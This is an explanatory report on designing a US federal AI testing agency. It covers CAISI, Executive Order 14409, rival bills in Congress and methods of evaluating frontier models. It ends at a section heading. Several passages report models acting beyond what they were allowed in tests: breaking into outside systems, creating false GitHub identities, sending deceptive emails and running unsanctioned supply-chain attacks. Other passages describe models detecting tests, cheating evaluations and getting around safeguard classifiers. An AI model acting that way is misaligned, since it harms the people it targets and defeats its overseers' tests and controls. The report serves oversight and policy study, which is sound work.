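# How to design a federal AI agency: testing, safety standards, liability and international coordination

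## What is a federal AI testing agency, and what does the United States have now?

A federal AI testing agency is a national government body that examines the most capable AI models for dangers to the public, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and reports or acts on what it finds. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023. Neither can stop a release or make a company hand over a model. Several rival bills in Congress would change that for the American agency. Pressure to pass them grew over the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests.

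The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The developer is the company that trains the model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output improves. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital, puts the finished model to use. Some developers publish the weights so that anyone can run and alter the model. Nobody can recall these open-weight models once people have copied them. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access.

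A law needs a more precise threshold than "most capable". The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sets it at 10^26 computing operations in training. This threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate the number from its training plan, before any testing. But a smaller model built with more skill may be just as dangerous. The bill also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or of 1 billion dollars in property damage, in one incident of certain listed kinds. The bill's strongest power depends on this definition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A model that does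 small harm to millions of people in separate incidents would not meet the definition.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A tester might give the model a computer network with a planted flaw and record whether it gets in, how often, and with how much help. Evaluations can also reveal behavior that testers did not set out to measure. In a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave two models internet access and switched off their main cyber safeguards. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating false identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

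A government's options after a result like that depend on the legal powers of the body that obtained it. A body that only measures can publish the finding or pass it to the company. A standard-setter specifies how to run a test or what result is acceptable, but companies can ignore the standard unless a law makes it binding. A regulator with the power to give orders can demand access, hold back a release or take a product off the market. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes binding rules and can ground aircraft. For AI, the United States has a small body that measures and some voluntary standards, but Congress has not given any agency the power to require a test before release.

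### CAISI and its agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the body that measures AI systems. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute remained and took its present name later that year. The new name fits a wider shift from AI safety toward AI security, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Safety in this sense means building human values into a model, while security mainly concerns cyberattacks and other outside threats.

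CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. They later renegotiated the terms to suit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. The department then deleted the announcement from its website, and officials gave no reason when Reuters asked, according to ARY News's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

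CAISI gets early access to some models and can tell their developers what is wrong with them. It cannot require repairs, delay a launch, or demand a model from a company that has not signed an agreement. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Its own duties are not set out in any statute. It manages the agreements, tests foreign models and, in theory, coordinates other agencies on AI risk, all at the administration's discretion. In June, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

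### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals-intelligence and code-breaking service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which protects civilian networks). It lists NIST among the bodies to consult and does not mention CAISI.

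For new models, the three lead agencies had 60 days to build classified tests for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government for that decision while the model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which can include the operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

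The order also covers cyber defense. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies share information about software flaws that AI tools find and decide which to patch first. CISA issues binding directives to civilian federal agencies and helps rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools.

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security considers this a minor concession by the president, because the order invokes no statute that would support compulsory permits and the courts would have blocked them. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives the clause more weight and reads it as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as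 the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. It also credits the order with building what a compulsory system would need most, a government test that can tell when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

Outsiders cannot tell how good the test is. The Federation of American Scientists, in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, objects that the NSA both helps to write the benchmark and rules on which models meet it, with no independent expert in a position to catch mistakes. A mistake might keep a harmless model off the market for weeks or let a dangerous one through. The order's threshold also covers only hacking, so a model with modest cyber skills that was very good at designing pathogens would fall below it. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers can decline to take part.

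### The framework in practice

The administration began to intervene in releases before the framework existed. Within two weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had to suspend access, and the Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable. CAISI's staff seem to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that their results affected the decision. It reported that the decision came out of a contest among people with influence over the president, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Later in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials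 approving access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

Think tanks on the right and left have both described this as licensing. By 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-of-center Foundation for American Innovation, had described a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime. In August, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, called the framework voluntary in name only. The label is a little loose, because the export controls rested on powers that Commerce already had and OpenAI received only a request. Still, a request carries more pressure when a company has just seen a competitor lose access to its own market. A licensing statute would normally include published criteria and a right of appeal. Under the order, the threshold is secret, and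 the final section denies companies any right they could enforce in court.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but it would not describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It presented the document to selected companies the next day. Three people familiar with the talks told Axios that only participants get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

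The public knows about the framework only through leaks. It reportedly applies to closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national-security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither phrase has a clear definition. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. By then their staff may have been using it for some time, and many oversight proposals don't cover this internal use. A mixed group of officials conducts the review, with no single agency in charge. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most.

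It is hard to say more about how well the reviews work because, as CBS News noted in September, neither the government nor the companies must publish results or even disclose that a review took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but he is an interested party. The White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story that Mint relayed in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and who has seen it. There is no public count of models reviewed, nor any public case of a developer changing a model because of a review.

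### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord. Its formal text is a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities through internal controls, set up a team to do this, work with outside auditors, and have an independent committee oversee the team. Trump called the deal morally binding, but it has no legal force.

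The deadlines came on 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have its internal team in place, hire its auditor and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not access. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these deadlines has passed, so compliance cannot yet be judged. On the terms the White House has described, each company picks its own auditor and a committee of its own board reviews the outcome, with no government body checking the auditor or the committee.

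In October Trump also named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI. The force is another body with a say over frontier models, and as with CAISI, no statute establishes it.

### After the midterms

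The 3 November elections shifted Congress toward the Democrats, who from January will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

The new Democratic majorities are too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and Democrats are four short. To override a veto, they would need 11 more senators, for a total of 67, and 31 more representatives, for a total of 290 in a full House. Trump may well use his veto. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech account of the December meeting, reports his view that nobody can put the brakes on AI. In a memorandum of 13 October, the Justice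 Department asked a new task force to advise on proposals that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The events of June showed that the administration is willing to intervene, but it objects to standing rules that would bind both companies and officials.

Some Republicans want compulsory rules. MeriTalk reported that Mike Lawler of New York joined Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, in a November bill that would require NSA reviews before release. Republican support for the FRONTIER Act has become less certain. Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

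### The work an agency would have to do

Whichever bill advances, an official will need access to each model before its public release, and Congress must decide whether that official may only examine the model, may set conditions on its release, or may block it. Congress must also decide whether the tests are run by civil servants or by private auditors licensed by the government. The tests must assess a model accurately even if it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The standards behind them will quickly become outdated, so lawmakers as well as engineers need to settle who revises them and how often. All of this requires money, computing power and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire. The agency needs a place in government where neither a company nor a White House faction can easily sideline it, and the law needs to define how it will work with the states,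 which have begun to write their own laws.

Testing before release will miss some problems, so an agency must hear of accidents soon enough to act and have the legal authority to stop a model already in use. When a model causes harm, courts need to know whether the developer, the deployer or the user pays. Workers and people whose data developers use to train models are asking for protections that no testing laboratory can provide, and Congress may or may not put these in the same law. The dispute over UK AISI's access has already raised the question of how much an American agency should share with its counterparts abroad, and when.

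## Which powers should the agency have before a model is released?

The designs before Congress differ most in who may block a model's release and on what grounds. They range from the weakest, under which developers show their models to the government voluntarily, to the strongest, which would bar anyone from training a large model until a new federal department has staff and rules in place. Of the three bills in between, only one would routinely make release depend on what government testers find.

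A hypothetical model illustrates the differences. Its developer earned $8 billion over the past three years, spent $15 billion on AI, and used 3 × 10^26 computing operations to train the model. Training ends on 1 March, and the company wants to release the model on 1 May. In mid-March, the company's testers find that the model, with its safeguards switched off, breaks into a copy of a hospital network in one in five attempts. The safeguards block most requests for such attacks, but a patient user can get around them.

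### Voluntary testing

Executive Order 14409, which is now in force, requires nothing of this company. Even if the company volunteers its model for review, the order gives no official the power to stop the release on 1 May.

The government would have to use some other law, as it did in June with its export-control directive to Anthropic. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government had never used this tool before and that the evaluation behind it was obscure and debatable.

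### Published frameworks and outside audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would make developers write down how they control severe risks and pay outsiders to check. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), it grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that they released in June and then split up. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors.

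The bill sorts developers into three tiers. It measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months and includes affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to 1 million dollars per violation per day |
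| Large frontier developer | Revenue above 50 million dollars and AI spending of at least 1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside firm for a yearly compliance audit; register with Commerce; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | As above, with a separate penalty of 10,000 dollars a day for operating without registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above 5 billion dollars and AI spending of at least 10 billion | Retain a licensed auditor that reports at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate | Up to 1 million dollars per violation per day for breaches of the audit duties |

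A company must meet both the training-spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. A startup that had spent $10 billion on training but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to have a safety framework. A company in the top tier could bear the fines. A single violation lasting a year would cost it at most $365 million, about 7 percent of the tier's minimum three-year revenue. Collecting a fine would require a lawsuit by the US Attorney General or the attorney general of any state that had signed up to receive the reports.

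The bill centers on the safety framework, a document in which the developer sets the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous and explains how it decides whether to release a model or let its own staff use it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Once a developer published its framework, the law would require the developer to follow it.

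That obligation is the most likely ground for stopping the imagined model. If the company's framework prohibits releasing any model that can break into a hospital network one time in five, a release on 1 May would violate the Act, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. If the framework sets a looser limit and still meets the minimum requirements, the company may release the model without official approval. The company must publish its report on the model by 1 May, including its risk assessment results, but may black out details to protect security or trade secrets.

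The licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization (IVO), can examine the model in March and April because its work covers internal use. If it finds the safeguards too weak and recommends better ones, the company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has 7 days to say whether that is enough. The bill sets a fine for failing to reply but none for replying that the company will do nothing, though Commerce may write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

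The Secretary of Commerce could still suspend the model by emergency order, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, no other federal official could restrict a model on that ground, and a company that defied the order would face up to $10 million per violation per day. A hospital break-in on a test network might not count as an imminent catastrophic risk, especially if the safeguards usually hold.

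*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, says the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm, so Commerce would often hear of trouble early but could do little about it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this type of private auditing, welcomed the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is happier with the design because he values its flexibility. It leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute and lets licensed auditors judge each company's framework.

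Two proposals from 19 November keep most of this structure. Trahan published a summary of her rewritten FRONTIER Act that day but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The rewrite would let stricter state rules stand, whereas the July bill would override state rules on the subjects it covers. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version also expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The disclosure and audit rules would matter in the imagined case if the company spent April using its unreleased model to develop the next one.

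The other proposal is an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections. Maloy said developers should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system goes into wide use, but the announcement does not mention government approval. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text. Senator Mark Warner (D-Virginia) has a different bill with the same name.

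### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the government do the testing itself. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up an evaluation program. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and a model deceiving the people who run it.

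Every covered developer must take part and hand over what the department requests, including code, training data and weights. A developer that does not comply cannot deploy its model. Violations carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

Under this bill, the imagined company would have to give up far more than under the FRONTIER Act. Energy Department testers would attack the safeguards as skilfully as sophisticated criminals would and send the company a formal report. Suppose the report confirms that the model breaks into one network in five and that a patient user can get it to do so. The company could still release the model on 1 May, because the bill bars deployment only by developers that fail to take part or to supply material. It requires no particular test result. It also sets no deadline for the tests, so officials who wanted to hold a model back might claim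 that its developer had not finished taking part. A court would probably have to decide whether they could block release on that basis.

The bill sets no pass mark because its purpose is to give Congress evidence for permanent rules. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary must send Congress a plan for federal oversight, with recommendations on matters such as licensing and certification. The program must also prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the bill lists nationalization as a possibility. The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

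Hawley and Blumenthal cited the summer's break-ins when they pressed for a vote in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). That same week, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with heavy rules.

### Review with the power to demand changes

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would link a model's release to its test results. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Before first releasing a covered model, and again after substantially modifying it, the developer would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make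 chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before deployment, MeriTalk reports. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

If the imagined company submits its model on 15 March, the first period ends on 14 April and the extension on 14 May, two weeks after the planned release. The NSA might recommend that the company check customers' identities before letting them use the model for security work, and the company would then have to build that check before releasing the model. An official can thus hold back a release because of a test result, without proving that a catastrophe is imminent. But if the NSA's testers are still busy with a competitor's model on 14 May, the company may release its own model unchanged.

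The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a problem with a plan in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models, but developers could release them once a deadline passed. If CAISI lacks the capacity to finish an evaluation in time, the model can be released without one. An administration that disliked the law could therefore weaken it by leaving CAISI posts empty. Without the deadline, the same vacancies would keep every new model off the market. Congress has to choose whether the public or the developer bears the risk when the government is slow.

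### A pause until the regulator exists

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would avoid that choice by pausing development first. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had issued the required safety rules, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

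During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and the new secretary would adjust the figure every year. The bill would separately ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry.

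If this law had already been in force, the imagined company could not have begun training. If the law took effect in March, the company could not release the finished model, however well it did in tests. The length of the pause would depend on how fast the president filled posts and Congress funded them. Opponents of AI could prolong it by withholding money, which reverses the incentive under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill. Unless the law made an exception, a ban on modification would also stop a developer from fixing a dangerous flaw in a model that people already use.

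### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Advocates and opponents of government approval both call it an "FDA for AI". In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the legal scholar Andrew Tutt argued that criminal law and private lawsuits were inadequate for regulating complex algorithms, and that a specialist federal agency should be able to keep some of them off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

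The Food and Drug Administration can demand proof before approving a drug because drug trials have endpoints, which are outcomes the company states in advance that it will measure, such as survival after five years. Before a company gives a new drug to people, it sends the agency a plan, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. Testing then moves from small groups to trials that often compare hundreds or thousands of patients on the drug with others on a placebo or an existing treatment. If the drug misses its endpoint, the agency can refuse approval for a reason that outsiders can check. Any approval is for a particular use at a particular dose.

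Unlike a drug reviewer, an AI reviewer has no agreed endpoint. If a model could break into hospital networks, nobody can say whether a success rate of 20 percent or 2 percent should bar its release. Passing a test also proves less, because testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model may have less skill or patience than the next attacker. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers keep retraining their models and customers connect them to tools that no tester saw. AI can also harm people who never used the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the patients who take it.

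In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether approval regulation suits frontier models. They define it as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and bases a government license at least partly on them. They see a weak fit because regulators would struggle to define the product and cannot reliably estimate the probability of many of the harms. Risks may also spread from one system to another, and several companies share the work of building and running a product. They don't rule approval out, and they expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to solve some of these problems.

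The FRONTIER Act has no approval step, but it raises a similar difficulty. Its auditors must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The FDA makes a comparable judgment about one drug for one group of patients, using trial data on both benefits and risks. The auditors would have to add up a general-purpose model's benefits across all its uses, then weigh them against a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

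Drug law is a better guide to deadlines. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, a company could generally sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the government objected or extended the period. In 1962 Congress replaced that rule with a requirement that the government approve a new drug before it could be sold. The American AI Security Act would start with a rule close to the 1938 one.

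### The dispute over mandatory review

Delay is the most obvious drawback of mandatory review. The imagined company loses only two weeks, but the NSA would also review substantial modifications. A developer that made such a change every two months would have a version under review for about half the year, or all year if the agency always took its extension. Critics of stricter controls warn that slower development would weaken American competitiveness, since foreign developers would not have to wait. Supporters can answer that customers keep the older version in the meantime, and that companies already accept delays of this size when they see a reason. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November that his company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security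 and alignment.

Review may also protect the large companies it restrains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. A big developer can spread the cost of lawyers and security staff over far more revenue than a newcomer can. The Cato Institute worries about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, even when the government licenses only the auditors. The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly address this problem, because its most expensive duties fall on companies with more than 5 billion dollars in revenue. S. 2938 has no revenue test, so a newcomer that trained one model above the threshold would owe the Energy Department the same cooperation as OpenAI would.

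A third objection is that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that in March the White House told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about testing give the objection some support, at least against a rule that a model must pass a fixed test. Those doubts are a weaker argument against the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which would require companies to supply evidence first and leave the permanent rules for later.

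The events of June also weaken the case against review, because they showed that the government will restrict models even without a review law. Cato concludes that developers need light and predictable rules. It also fears that officials could use unfounded safety claims to block companies they dislike, and sees private auditors as a safeguard. Supporters of mandatory review can use the same episode to argue for published criteria and a fixed timetable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment when a developer violates clear standards or its model poses a substantial risk to the public. Such a procedure would be less arbitrary than what happened to Anthropic, though it would not make the underlying tests more accurate.

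Other critics think that review before release comes too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. Its *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises S. 2938 but faults it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. The summer's break-ins support this criticism because they happened during tests, and a decision about public release does not control what a model does inside its developer's test environment. The FRONTIER Act's audits and quarterly reports do cover internal use, but unless a catastrophe is imminent, they mostly inform the government and do not stop the activity.

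Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, would apply earlier, requiring companies to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. The government could block models that independent testing showed to be unsafe. The outline also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These proposals go beyond the draft bill that Anthropic had already shared with Congress. Under that bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by asking a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

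Amodei still rejects a full pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Casar replied that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". If evaluators can recognize a model that is about to escape its developer's control, early review and a waiting period give them time to act. Otherwise, a favorable test result is weak evidence that the model is safe, and the case for not training it is stronger. But an American pause would not bind developers elsewhere.

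The president could also veto any of these bills. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But he thinks an override would be hard to achieve at today's level of concern, or would require Congress to weaken the rules. He sees signs that whistleblower protections, incident reporting to Congress and "kill switches" might attract the necessary two-thirds majorities, though none of those measures would let an official refuse a release.

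## How would the agency test a model?

A government evaluation is an experiment. Testers agree on access with the developer, choose a kind of harm to look for, and build tasks that imitate it. They give the model tools and time, count its successes, compare the count with a limit, and write a report. For example, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test that the British institute ran in April 2026, in which Anthropic's model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. An official deciding whether to allow a release would need to know how reliable that result is.

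### Agreeing on access

Testers want a version of the model with its filters off. In the version customers use, developers run filters called classifiers that block requests for help with attacks. If an attack fails on that version, the model may have lacked the skill, or a filter may have stopped it. Testers need to know what the model can do without the filters because attackers sometimes get around them, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them. Testers also test the filters separately by trying to trick the model into helping.

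They also want a developer's internal-only models and the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A trace may reveal that the model suspected it was being tested or gave up on purpose.

Today developers grant this access voluntarily. In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Its agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI has begun working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate a model while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such methods might help when a developer will not hand over its weights and the government will not reveal its test questions.

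UK AISI has good access to models, but with gaps. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes deep access to their systems in 2025 to look for weaknesses in safeguards. But UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that Anthropic had given no organization outside the United States access to that model.

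Testers have the most freedom with open-weight models, which they can run without dealing with the developer. CAISI ran its own copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on cloud computers, using DeepSeek's recommended settings. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department demand the weights of American models too.

### Choosing a threat and building the tasks

Testers start from a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. In 2024, UK AISI argued that government testers have an advantage here because they can bring national-security information and expertise to a test. For example, a company may not know which hospital systems a foreign intelligence service has been probing.

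Cyber tests are the easiest to make realistic, because software on a test network has the same flaws as software on a real one. The simplest kind is a capture-the-flag task, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts at them. Each task tests only one or two skills, but a real attacker has to combine many.

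UK AISI built a larger test to measure that, a cyber range (a simulated network) called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in 4 sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates the control systems of an industrial site. But it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

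Chemical and biological tests cannot go as far as having a model help make a pathogen, so testers divide the work into parts. They ask the model open-ended science questions, have it write laboratory protocols, and describe failed experiments for it to diagnose. UK AISI has found that models outperform PhD-level experts at all three. These tests measure the quality of the model's advice, but not whether a beginner could follow it with real equipment. The direct way to find that out is a trial in which some beginners have the model's help with a harmless procedure and others do not. Such a trial would be hard to recruit for, run and analyze within a 30-day review.

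Open-weight biological models pose a further problem because users can retrain them. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on removing dangerous material from the training data as a safeguard for models that work with proteins. The method worked well on the model as released but might stop working after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. An agency would have to test these models' safeguards, try to undo them, and then test them again.

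Loss-of-control tests cover both what a model could do without human permission and what it tends to do. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists self-copying online and deceiving people among the abilities to test. The institute has since built one set of tasks on self-copying and another on escaping a sandbox, the sealed computing environment where a test runs.

To measure tendencies, testers give the model an ordinary goal and watch for harmful steps that nobody requested. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which slip malicious code into software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra did this in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government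 tests* (The Next Web, 2026). These rates are useful for comparing models in the same scenario, but they don't estimate how often Astra would misbehave in an office.

### Giving the model a fair chance

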